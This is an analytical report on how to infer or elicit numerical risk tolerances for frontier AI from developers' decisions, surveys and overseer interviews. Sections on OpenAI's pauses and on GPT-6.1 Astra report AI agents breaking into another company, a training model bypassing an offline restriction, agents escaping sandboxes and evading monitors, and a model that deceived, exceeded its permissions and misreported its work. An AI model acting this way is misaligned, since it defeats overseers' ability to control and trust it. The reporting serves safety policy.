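Publishing a number would put a developer at some competitive disadvantage even if the number weren't binding. If Anthropic recommended a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year and estimated its own risk at 1 in 1,000, journalists would report that its risk was ten times its own limit, while a competitor that had published nothing would escape the comparison. Anthropic relies on this kind of embarrassment to make its Frontier Safety Roadmap work, since the roadmap's goals are public but not binding. But GovAI notes that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and that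 companies that move early may gain influence over later regulation. A company that proposed a sensible limit for everyone might benefit if a government adopted it.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because developers and governments can change the probability. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he adds that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He could say how small they should be without promising that Anthropic will reach that level before its competitors.

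## Inferring a risk tolerance from an institution's decisions

Amodei doesn't say how small a risk would have to be to be acceptable, but Anthropic still has to decide whether to train and release each model. An outsider can try to infer from these decisions how much risk the company was willing to accept. The result is a revealed tolerance, the level of risk that an institution's decisions imply it will accept, whether or not it has written one down.

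### From decisions to bounds

The procedure has four steps:

1. List the occasions on which the institution went ahead, delayed or stopped.
2. Find out how large the decision-makers believed the risk was each time.
3. Take the highest risk they accepted and the lowest risk they refused. The tolerance should lie between those figures.
4. Adjust for what the institution stood to gain and what else it could have done.

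This assumes that the institution follows a simple rule. It goes ahead only if the probability of a loss, p, multiplied by the size of the loss, L, is below the benefit, B:

> p × L < B, or equivalently p < B ÷ L

The implied threshold is therefore B ÷ L. If a release would bring $1 billion in benefits and the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the threshold is 1 in 1,000. (In Learned Hand's formula for negligence, B stood for the burden of a precaution. Here it is the benefit of going ahead.)

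A hypothetical developer released one model when it put the chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion at 1 in 10,000, and held back another when it put the chance at 1 in 500. If both models offered the same benefits, the developer's tolerance lies somewhere between those probabilities. It accepted an expected loss of $100 million and refused one of $2 billion. The upper bound is twenty times the lower one, so nobody could predict from these two decisions whether the developer would release a model at 1 in 2,000.

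Suppose the developer's estimates were ten times too low. The developer acted on what it believed, so its tolerance still lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 500. But the released model exposed the public to a risk of 1 in 1,000. Measured by actual risk, the developer's cut-off was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50. Anyone who cited the release as proof that people already live with a risk of 1 in 10,000 would be understating the risk tenfold.

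If the developer held back the second model for commercial reasons, perhaps because it had too few chips to serve customers, that decision no longer sets an upper bound on the risk it would accept. The developer might have been willing to accept a risk of 1 in 500, or even 1 in 5.

| Case | Highest risk accepted | Lowest risk refused |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates, model held back for safety | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 |
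| Estimates ten times too low, bounds in actual risk | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Accurate estimates, model held back for commercial reasons | 1 in 10,000 | None |
| Estimates ten times too low, model held back for commercial reasons, bounds in actual risk | 1 in 1,000 | None |

A company's decision to release a model is better evidence of its risk tolerance than a decision to withhold one. Even if the company releases the model to make money, it has accepted the risk it believed it was taking. A decision to withhold is harder to interpret because the company may have many reasons and may cite safety because it sounds best.

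Delays are harder to interpret. Suppose the developer could release the second model now, at a risk of 1 in 500, or spend two months and $300 million on safeguards that would cut the risk to 1 in 5,000. The safeguards would reduce the expected loss from $2 billion to $200 million, so the delay is worth it. But if no better safeguards were available and the release was worth $3 billion, the same developer would go ahead at 1 in 500, because the release would be worth more than the expected loss. The delay shows that the developer thought reducing the risk was worth two months and $300 million, but the developer may still have found the original risk tolerable.

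The adjustment for benefits also depends on whose benefits and losses count. If a company with only $50 billion to lose stands to gain $1 billion and considers only its own money, its threshold is 1 in 50, twenty times the threshold for society as a whole. A developer's revealed tolerance may mostly reflect how little of the damage it would have to pay for.

### Acceptable risk in hunting, flying and electricity

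In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer the risk tolerance of a whole society. He compared activities such as hunting, skiing, smoking, driving, flying and using electricity. For each he estimated the deaths per hour of exposure and the benefit, which he measured by what people spent on the activity or what it added to their income. He assumed that society had reached a roughly acceptable balance between risk and benefit through trial and error.

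Starr concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from activities they choose than from ones imposed on them. He also found that the accepted risk rose with roughly the third power of the benefit, so a technology with ten times the benefit could carry about 1,000 times the risk. Under the simple rule, which scales risk in proportion to benefit, it could carry only ten times the risk. A regulator adjusting an AI developer's bounds for benefits would therefore get very different answers from the two methods, and Starr's curve is based on only a handful of activities.

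In *Revealed Preferences*, written for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, Otway and Cohen (1975) commented on Starr's relationships. They agreed that society's risk preferences matter in decisions on large technological systems, but pointed out that researchers can also find these preferences through surveys, as Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues did a few years later. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, drew on psychology, sociology and political science to examine the idea of a "socially acceptable" threshold, and doubted that anyone could identify one.

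Starr's method also treats putting up with a risk as agreeing to it. To consent to a risk, a person has to know about it and have a real chance to refuse. Many smokers started before scientists had shown how deadly smoking was, and a family living downwind of a factory may be unable to afford to move. The level of risk they were exposed to may be quite different from what they would have accepted.

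The same problem arises if someone argues that the public has accepted the risks of AI by using chatbots. Giving up chatbots would barely reduce a person's chance of dying in an epidemic that a terrorist starts with a chatbot's help, so even somebody who considered that risk outrageous would have little reason to stop and lose the benefits.

Past choices can also be mistakes. *Risk within reason* argues that society often puts too much weight on unlikely but striking dangers, such as terrorism, and on frontier technologies whose risks are hard to estimate, and too little on cars and diet. If that is right, a tolerance inferred from decisions about new technologies could be too strict. The article also predicts extravagant spending on safety when the people at risk don't share the cost. An AI developer has the opposite incentive, because it pays for the safeguards while other people bear most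 of the danger.

### What a year of life costs

The largest collection of this kind of evidence is in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), for which Tengs and colleagues gathered published economic analyses of 587 American measures. They included any behavioural or technological strategy that reduces the chance of premature death in a target population. They divided each measure's net cost by the years of life it saves, and revised the figures where they could to make them comparable.

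| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medical care | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Control of toxic substances | $2,800,000 |
| All 587 measures | $42,000 |

Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median cost per year of life saved was about 150 times as high for controlling toxic substances as for medicine.

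If a government adopts a measure that costs $2.8 million per year of life saved, then under the simple rule it values that year at $2.8 million or more. If it then turns down a measure that costs $19,000 per year, it values a year at less than $19,000, and no single value fits both decisions. A developer's decisions can conflict in the same way. If it releases one model at a risk of 1 in 300 but refuses to release another at a lower risk of 1 in 2,000, no fixed tolerance explains both choices unless the benefits or alternatives differed.

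The medians alone don't prove that anyone was inconsistent, because they may include measures that were analysed but never adopted. But some expensive measures were adopted. According to a summary by NCPA, an American think tank, the United States spent $2.8 million a year on controlling radioactive emissions from plants that refine phosphorus. This saved at most one life a decade, at a cost of $5.4 million per year of life. Some of the gap between medicine and toxic substances may reflect values, since people might reasonably pay more to prevent risks they didn't choose, as Starr's results suggest. The rest could be error, or pressure from whichever industry or campaign was better organised, but the cost figures don't show how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

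### Beliefs and values

AI researchers have studied a more general version of this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program is designed to infer a person's goals from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the explanation of a person's behaviour into two parts. One is a reward function, which scores each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. The other is a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes.

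Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, provided there are no limits on the planner, the process that turns goals into actions. For any goals, one can define a planner that produces the observed behaviour. Watching someone for longer doesn't help, because the proof holds even for an observer who already knows what that person would do in every situation.

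Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. One absurd explanation is that the person wants nothing and just behaves as they do. Another is that they hate everything they do and always choose what they hate most. For any sensible explanation, there is also one of similar complexity with exactly opposite goals. To rule these explanations out, the observer has to add "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they make mistakes, which observation alone can't supply.

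An observer can safely assume that an AI company's managers don't want a pandemic, which rules out perverse explanations of their decisions but doesn't reveal how much risk they tolerate. A developer that released a model it believed posed a risk of 1 in 10,000, and held back another at 1 in 500, might have a tolerance of 1 in 1,000. A second developer might believe that the same models pose risks of 1 in 100 and 1 in 5, and have a tolerance of 1 in 10. It would also release the first model and hold back the second. An outsider couldn't distinguish the two developers by these decisions, even though the second's risk estimates and tolerance are all 100 times higher.

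To tell the two developers apart, the outsider needs evidence of their beliefs that is independent of their decisions, such as a risk estimate recorded before each decision. Even that may not be enough if the wish to release a model influences the estimate. Holden Karnofsky felt a similar pressure under Anthropic's old policy. If managers talk an estimate down from 1 in 500 to 1 in 10,000 so that they can release a model, the company will appear from the record to have a strict risk tolerance.

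### The tolerance behind a capability threshold

SaferAI argues in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* that when companies set capability thresholds in their frameworks, they choose an implicit risk tolerance, "whether they realize it or not". It describes a typical conversation about whether the safeguards for a given capability level are good enough. One person thinks a scenario that could kill more than a million people is quite likely. The other puts it at about 5% and considers this acceptable because the risk can't be made much lower and inaction would be at least as dangerous.

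The second person has accepted more than 50,000 expected deaths over an unstated period. SaferAI says its staff often had conversations like this, but it doesn't attribute the 5% to any company. It suspects some developers make such estimates privately and don't publish them because numbers "seem unserious".

An analyst can infer the risk tolerance implied by a threshold by estimating the risk from a model just below it. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards only once a model can guide a novice through every step of making a biological weapon. If a model just short of that capability has a 1 in 2,000 yearly chance of contributing to an attack, the framework implies that the company accepts that chance without the extra safeguards. If another analyst puts the chance at 1 in 50, the implied tolerance is forty times higher. As SaferAI points out, every threshold allows some level of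 risk, but that level is unknown until someone estimates it, and the company may never have considered it and might not defend it.

OpenAI has proposed a new kind of threshold that would be even harder to translate into a risk tolerance. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and say society should decide how far that is. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Two companies could therefore reach the same limit with models that pose very different risks, so the limit would imply a different tolerance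 for each.

### OpenAI's pauses and restarts

OpenAI made several decisions in 2026 that should suit the procedure. In July its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then imposed a two-week pause on one kind of training for its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed time to meet its standards for monitoring, alignment and security.

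This was a delay, so it doesn't give an upper bound, but it does give a clue about what OpenAI would pay for safety. Help Net Security reports that the new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. Suppose, using invented figures, that this computing costs $1 billion a year without monitoring and that a disaster would cost $1 trillion. If OpenAI is paying the extra $200 million only to prevent such a disaster, it must believe that monitoring lowers the yearly chance of one by at least 1 in 5,000. Even then, the payment wouldn't show how much remaining risk OpenAI was willing to accept.

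In September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the model it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, with stronger safeguards. The release implies that OpenAI's risk tolerance is at least as high as the risk it believed remained after the safeguards. But without OpenAI's estimate of that risk, we can't put a number on that minimum.

On 20 September an OpenAI research model in training, which was supposed to work offline, bypassed a restriction and reached a public chatbot. Monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

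OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI had first set teams of AI agents to attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed those flaws. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

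That is the nearest OpenAI came to publishing a criterion for the restart. It was evidently willing to accept some chance that agents would find a difficult route, or an easy one that its tests had missed, but it gave no estimate of that chance or of the harm that might follow. It may also have been wrong about its own defences. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

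### The model that "didn't quite meet the bar"

The best candidate for a refusal to release a model is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October. In tests, it was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what it had permission to do (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was always "a trade-off" with safety and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

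OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so its limit for this kind of behaviour apparently lies between the levels the two models showed. Outsiders with access to the test results could use this range to judge the next release. But the range, like the limits on xAI's benchmark scores, describes how a model behaves in tests, and OpenAI hasn't published a way to convert that behaviour into a probability of harm.

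Even this bound depends on the alternatives. Customers could already use GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI gave up only the improvement when it held back the successor. It might have released the successor if it had had nothing else to sell. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a poor product, whether or not it could cause a disaster. Mint reports that OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent with hard tasks and ensuring it didn't act without authorisation, which is as much a question of quality as of safety.

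OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the decision as holding the model back to allow "more time to meet our safety standards", which would make it another delay. InfoCom reports that OpenAI also says its training pause hurt its competitive position, and that it didn't know whether other laboratories had comparable standards. If it did hurt OpenAI's position, a purely commercial explanation of the pause is less likely, but the only evidence of the harm is OpenAI's own account.

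### What a "low" rating can bound

Developers sometimes rate the severity of a risk in words when they report a decision. OpenAI tested new safeguards before redeploying a model inside the company, and reports that the harmful actions they missed were "all judged to be low-severity". In one, the model tried and failed to access other employees' computing resources. OpenAI was willing to redeploy the model despite such misses, but the rating covers only the severity of actions in a small set of replayed cases, not how often the safeguards would miss something worse.

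A developer's rating of overall risk as "low" is slightly more useful. Suppose the people who chose the word would use it for any risk from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. If the developer then releases the model, an outsider can infer only that the developer tolerates a risk of at least 1 in a million, though it may have accepted one as high as 1 in 1,000.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's decisions are no easier to turn into numbers. In August it announced that it had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. In November it postponed the early training of its next model until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as explaining that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security "than we had at that time". He said no incident had prompted this delay.

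The delay shows that Anthropic considered its existing protections inadequate for the next model, but not how inadequate. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Any estimate of Anthropic's security risk made before it found those issues would probably have been too low, so its earlier decisions may have exposed the public to more risk than it believed it was accepting. The three-week suspension of its models in June doesn't belong on the list of Anthropic's decisions, because the government ordered it.

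Amodei estimates a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and his company, Anthropic, has kept building AI. This doesn't show that Anthropic tolerates a 25% chance of catastrophe, because some risk would remain if the company stopped. Amodei considers a halt to AI development both infeasible and undesirable, and argues that a careful company can make the total risk lower than it would be if the company didn't exist.

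Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. The critic thezvi sees no explanation of why Amodei believes it can be, or of how he would find out if he were wrong. But the inference depends on what Amodei believes, whether or not he is right. If he thinks Anthropic's work lowers the total risk, he would continue even if his tolerance for added risk were zero, so his decision to continue sets no lower bound on that tolerance.

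## Asking overseers for a threshold

Decisions reveal little about risk tolerance, so it makes sense to ask the people who make them. Their answer is an expressed tolerance, the level of risk that a person or institution claims to accept. The most useful people to ask are overseers, meaning the company directors, regulators, ministers and legislators who can set or veto a risk limit. If asked simply how much risk is acceptable, an overseer will probably reply "as little as possible". Decision analysts have developed better questions, though mostly for choices about health, engineering and the environment.

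### One session from start to finish

In a hypothetical interview with the head of a national AI regulator, the interviewer first agrees with her on the role in which she will answer. As a private citizen she might reject any risk, but as a regulator she also has to consider people who want the product. The interviewer therefore asks what limit she would apply in office if the law left the choice to her.

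The next step is to define the harmful event: within one year, somebody uses one developer's models to carry out a biological attack that kills between 1,000 and 10,000 people and would not have happened without those models. The upper figure excludes larger disasters so that the overseer can set a separate limit for them.

Next, the interviewer separates facts from values by telling the regulator to assume that the experts have estimated the probability of such an attack correctly and that the model is about as useful as other new releases. Without that instruction, she might refuse a risk of 1 in 10,000 only because she suspects the experts of understating it. Touzet and colleagues similarly would use structured questioning of experts to estimate risks, but leave risk tolerance to policymakers and democratic deliberation.

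The interviewer now offers probabilities from both extremes and works inwards:

| Yearly probability of the attack | Her answer |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Refuse |
| 1 in 10 million | Accept |
| 1 in 1,000 | Refuse |
| 1 in a million | Accept |
| 1 in 10,000 | Refuse |
| 1 in 100,000 | Refuse, after some thought |
| 1 in 300,000 | Unsure |

The overseer's limit lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year. Pressing her for an exact figure would probably produce a guess. Starting from only one end of the scale would also be a mistake, because after refusing 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, she might accept 1 in 1,000 because it sounds so much better.

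To see whether the range depends on the wording, the interviewer asks whether she would accept a 0.1% chance of such an attack over the next hundred years. She says yes, although that is almost exactly the same as the 1 in 100,000 a year she refused a few minutes earlier. The interviewer shows her both answers and asks which one she stands by, without hinting at a preference, because the arithmetic shows only that she can't hold both. She decides that she accepted 0.1% only because it sounded small, and keeps her refusal.

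The interviewer then changes the death toll to between 100,000 and 1 million, a hundred times higher, and she gives the same range as before. At the same probability, the expected deaths are also a hundred times higher, so to keep them constant she would need a limit between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million. With the steeper slope of −2 on the F/N diagram, the limit would be between 1 in a billion and 1 in 10 billion. After hearing this, she settles on 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million. She may have reconsidered, or she may just have deferred to the arithmetic, so the interviewer records both answers.

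The written record should include the overseer's role, the event, the assumptions, both ranges and every answer she changed. If she sits on a board with four colleagues and one of them refuses to accept any risk above 1 in 10 million for the smaller attack, the record should include that dissent. Her range for that attack is wide, spanning a factor of ten, but it is enough to decide many cases. For example, a model with a risk of 1 in 5,000 fails and one with a risk of 1 in 20 million passes.

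### Other ways to ask

Health researchers often use a standard gamble, a choice between a certain outcome and a bet. They might ask a patient whether she would stay ill or have an operation that could cure or kill her, and vary the chance of death until she has no preference. For AI, the certain outcome could be keeping today's models, and the bet could be a new model that brings an effective cancer treatment but carries some chance of a disaster. If an overseer has no preference when the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, that is the highest risk she would accept for that benefit. The method works badly for very small probabilities, because people tend to overvalue certainty and have little feeling for the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. It also requires the kind of trade-off that made participants in the hospital experiment angry with Robert.

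Swing weighting is less confrontational. The overseer imagines a policy that is bad in every respect, leaving a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an attack and delaying new medicines by five years. She gives 100 points to the improvement she wants most, then scores the others in proportion. Suppose she gives 100 points to cutting the risk to 1 in a million and 50 to removing the delay. She then considers the five-year delay as bad as an extra yearly risk of about 1 in 2,000. If her values are proportional, she would accept an extra yearly risk of about 1 in 10,000 to get the medicines one year sooner. If she had earlier refused a risk of 1 in 100,000, she would need to explain the discrepancy.

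The weights are only meaningful if people consider the size of each improvement, and they often don't. If the risk started at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the reduction would be about ten times smaller and should get about a tenth of the weight, but someone who thinks "safety matters most" may still give it 100 points.

In a paired comparison, the overseer sees two scenarios and chooses the one she would rather allow. She might compare a 1 in 10,000 chance of 1,000 deaths with a 1 in a million chance of 100,000 deaths, which have the same expected toll. Six scenarios make 15 pairs, and an analyst can use her choices to estimate how heavily she weighs probability and severity. People find such choices easier than naming a number, but they may look only at the death toll, or prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Her choices also only rank the scenarios, and she might consider none of them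 acceptable, so the interviewer has to let her reject both scenarios in a pair.

An overseer can also draw her own F/N line by marking the highest yearly frequency she would accept for accidents with at least 10, 1,000 and 100,000 deaths, and joining the marks. This covers many sizes of disaster at once. But misplacing a mark by one gridline changes the limit tenfold, and extending the line sets limits for disasters she never considered. The interviewer can guard against these errors by reading several points on the line back to her as sentences. British officials already work with a related diagram in the National Risk Register, which, according to Touzet and colleagues, plots dangers from pandemics to cyberattacks by likelihood and impact. It shows how large officials think the risks are, but not what level they would accept.

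### How questions shape the answers

A number that people hear first can pull their own answers towards it, an effect called anchoring. In 1978, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how many Americans died each year from various causes. They told some people that about 50,000 died in motor accidents and others that about 1,000 died from electrocution. Both figures were accurate, but people who had heard the larger figure gave higher estimates for most other causes.

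An interviewer trying to help could easily do the same to an overseer. HSE's criterion for industrial sites, extended to 1,000 deaths at a slope of −1, gives 1 in 100,000 a year, which happens to be the edge of the invented regulator's range. That comparison is useful after she has answered, but if she had seen HSE's figure first, nobody could tell whether the limit was her own. With a panel, the interviewer can start half the members at the loose end and half at the strict end, and report the gap between the two groups' answers.

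The regulator gave the same answer for a hundred times as many deaths, which is an example of insensitivity to scale. In a study from the early 1990s, Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups what they would pay to stop 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People seem to have responded to the idea of saving birds rather than to the number saved. An overseer may similarly react to the idea of a massacre, which would make her limit for 1,000 deaths a poor guide to her limit for a million.

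She may also have had no limit before the interview and formed one while answering. Psychologists have found that the method of asking can even reverse a preference. Many people choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over a long shot at a large one, but set a higher selling price on the long shot. If a standard gamble gives 1 in 10,000 and an F/N line gives 1 in a million, neither is clearly the overseer's true tolerance, so the record should include both.

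For AI, overseers may have to form a preference when they are asked for one. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, points out that AI is moving into work that used to rely on human instinct, such as emergency response and deciding which patients to treat first. Society has never agreed on an acceptable failure rate for such work, so a process for setting one must create the agreement. That is a good reason to give overseers time, opposing arguments and a chance to change their minds, rather than treat their answers in a single interview as a preference they already held.

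### Combining several people's answers

Most limits need the agreement of a board or committee, where a confident chair can sway everyone else. Delphi rounds, which Saeri and colleagues used to collect experts' estimates of AI risks, reduce this problem by keeping answers anonymous. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a group discussion. Each member studies the question and answers privately. The group then sees the anonymous answers, discusses the reasons for them and answers privately again. The organiser combines the second set of answers, so members don't have to reach a consensus.

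Both methods work better for factual questions than for questions of value. An organiser can test experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well, but no such test exists for judgments about how many deaths are tolerable. A panel may converge because its members heard a good argument or because they got tired of disagreeing.

Averaging members' thresholds also makes little sense, because it produces a risk level that the stricter members have rejected. If one member would accept 1 in 1,000 and another only 1 in a million, the ordinary average is about 1 in 2,000 and the geometric average about 1 in 32,000.

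*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) looks for rules that turn individual judgements into collective consent. Each person ranks the options and marks the ones they find acceptable. The simplest rule approves any option that a fixed share of people accept, such as half or 90%. But this rule doesn't distinguish a few scattered objectors with mild doubts from a united minority with strong ones.

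One of their alternatives gives minorities a veto in proportion to their size. A group can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and all prefer more than a certain share of the options to it. That share is one minus the group's share of the panel. Suppose ten overseers consider five yearly risk limits: 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. Seven would accept any of them. The other three always prefer a stricter limit and find the two loosest unacceptable. Because they make up 30% of the panel, they must prefer more than 70% of the options to the one they want to block. They prefer four of the five limits (80%) to 1 in 1,000, so they can block it, but they prefer only three (60%) to 1 in 10,000, so they can't block that one.

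The rule's result depends on who writes the list. If somebody adds two absurd limits, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the three can block those, but they can no longer block the dangerous limit of 1 in 1,000. It survives because they now prefer only four of the seven limits (57%) to it. Dong and colleagues favour a variant in which a minority's blocking power also depends on how many people approve of the option it challenges, which may limit this trick. They tested their rules on data about elections, the ethics of AI and moral choices, but not on risk limits.

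### What the public has answered

*How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff et al., 1978) is the best-known attempt to measure how much risk people say they will tolerate. It was a response to Starr, who had assumed that existing levels of risk were roughly acceptable. The 76 participants, all members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power and smoking. They also judged how many times safer each would have to be, or how many times riskier it could be, to reach an acceptable level of risk.

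Participants generally considered current risks too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption. They also saw little connection between an activity's risks and its benefits. But when they adjusted each risk to an acceptable level, they accepted higher risks from more beneficial activities, much as Starr would have expected. Qualities such as whether people choose a risk and how much they dread it also helped predict the trade-off.

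These answers were multiples of the present risk, so they reflected both how much risk participants would accept and how large they believed the present risk to be. Suppose a participant thought nuclear power was 100 times as dangerous as it really was and wanted it to be ten times safer. She would have accepted ten times the actual risk, though her answer appeared to demand a stricter limit. The sample was also small and came from one organisation, so the study is better evidence that people can answer such questions than of what the American public would accept.

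The most direct recent survey on AI covered 933 Australians in 2025. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, summarises three questions that bear on tolerance:

| What the researchers asked about | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether AI should be at least as safe as commercial aviation | 94% expected it to be |
| A ten-year delay to advanced AI that cuts catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5% | 80% in favour |
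| A 1% catastrophic risk in return for solving climate change and 20 more years of life | Half would refuse |

The third question is a standard gamble with only one step. It shows that half the respondents have a limit below 1%, even for enormous benefits, but not how far below. The question about delay shows what people would give up to reduce the risk, but they might still reject the remaining 0.5%.

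The aviation result gives the strictest-sounding limit but is the hardest to interpret. Noetel compares flying, which kills about 150 people a year, with experts' estimates of AI risk, and concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier. That implies 600,000 expected deaths a year, or five airliners crashing every day, as he imagines it, with about 330 people on each. But people who want AI to be as safe as flying may just mean "very safe", without knowing the figure for flying or thinking about expected deaths. If everybody answered both questions, at least 44% wanted aviation-level safety but did not refuse a 1% chance of catastrophe. An interviewer could have asked them about this contradiction, which is hard to do in a questionnaire.

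Other surveys ask people to estimate a risk rather than say how much of it they would tolerate. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction "in the next decade or two". Respondents answered on a slider that moved from 0% in steps of 1%, so nobody could choose 1 in 10,000. They could separately say whether AI progress should speed up, continue, slow down or pause. A respondent who put the chance of extinction at 5% and wanted a slowdown presumably found 5% too high, but might have objected just as much to 0.01%.

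### Proposals for AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, has a technical reason to want a numerical risk threshold. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to develop mathematical guarantees that an AI system controlling, for example, an electricity grid would keep the probability of harm below some bound. Such a proof can't begin until somebody chooses the bound. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) planned for diverse stakeholder groups to deliberate about acceptable risks, and for the resulting process to be used for "go/no-go decisions" about new deployments.

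In October 2024 the agency offered £3.4 million for two to six teams to work on such questions for up to 18 months. Its call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), includes the questions of which methods can best elicit "societal risk curves", meaning F/N lines, and how to bargain between people whose risk tolerances are irreconcilable. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on the winners lists six funded teams. Two of their projects are close to the problem of setting a limit. One is by Markus Brill, a co-author of the paper on collective consent, and the other is by Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation, who works on deliberative specifications for AI. The other four teams cover subjects such as AI that follows the law and ways to verify safety without revealing private data.

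The programme has since moved towards software verification and cybersecurity, partly because AI advanced faster than its planners expected. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's updated plan of May 2026, Ammann still wants stakeholders to deliberate over acceptable risks, and adds that their preferences may be only partly known. The programme is due to end in 2027. Its documents describe research into how to ask overseers for a risk limit, but report no limit that an overseer has chosen. Even a successful method would have to cover much more for a general-purpose model than for a power grid.

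A citizens' assembly would put the question to the public under better conditions than a survey. Organisers choose members by lottery to resemble the population, pay them, and let them question experts over several weekends before they vote. Ireland used an assembly of 99 citizens to consider abortion before its 2018 referendum, so the format can handle questions on which people hold sacred values. ARIA's call for proposals cites a related format, the Collective Intelligence Project's "alignment assemblies", as a possible model.

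An assembly on AI risk could go through every step of the regulator's interview, and its members would have time to notice when they contradicted themselves. But organisers choose the experts and the first numbers that members hear, so anchoring would be a danger here too. The members also have no power to approve or stop a model, so their answer would only be advice unless an overseer adopted it.

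In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (2025), Newman, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, describe the thresholds they recommend in eight areas of risk, including weapons, cyberattacks, deception and discrimination. They want government, academia and civil society to help set the final thresholds, with a margin of safety for uncertainty. A written proposal gives such a group something to accept or reject, though it may also anchor their judgment. The article defines an intolerable risk threshold as the measurable point at which dangerous scenarios "become possible", so the people deliberating would still have to decide what probability is too high.

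Few of these methods have been tried with the people who would have to use the resulting threshold. Fischhoff and colleagues questioned members of a civic organisation, Noetel's team questioned the public, and the experts in the Delphi study estimated risks without setting limits. *Bounding the Black Box* reported in April 2026 that no major jurisdiction had yet taken the regulatory action needed to set acceptable failure rates for AI. The closest precedent with real overseers is probably the NRC, whose commissioners chose their safety goals after workshops, rival proposals and a two-year trial. Nothing in the agency's history of that process suggests that anyone asked each commissioner separately at what probability they would say no.

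## Arrangements that make a number safer to state

An overseer who settles on a limit in a private interview may still refuse to publish it, because publishing would expose her to the lawsuits, headlines and rivals that made her cautious. Several arrangements could reduce those dangers, though they would usually leave disaster victims or voters somewhat worse off.

### A number that no company wrote

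If a regulator sets the limit, victims' lawyers can't show a jury emails in which the company's managers chose a looser one. The company only has to show that it met the same limit as everyone else.

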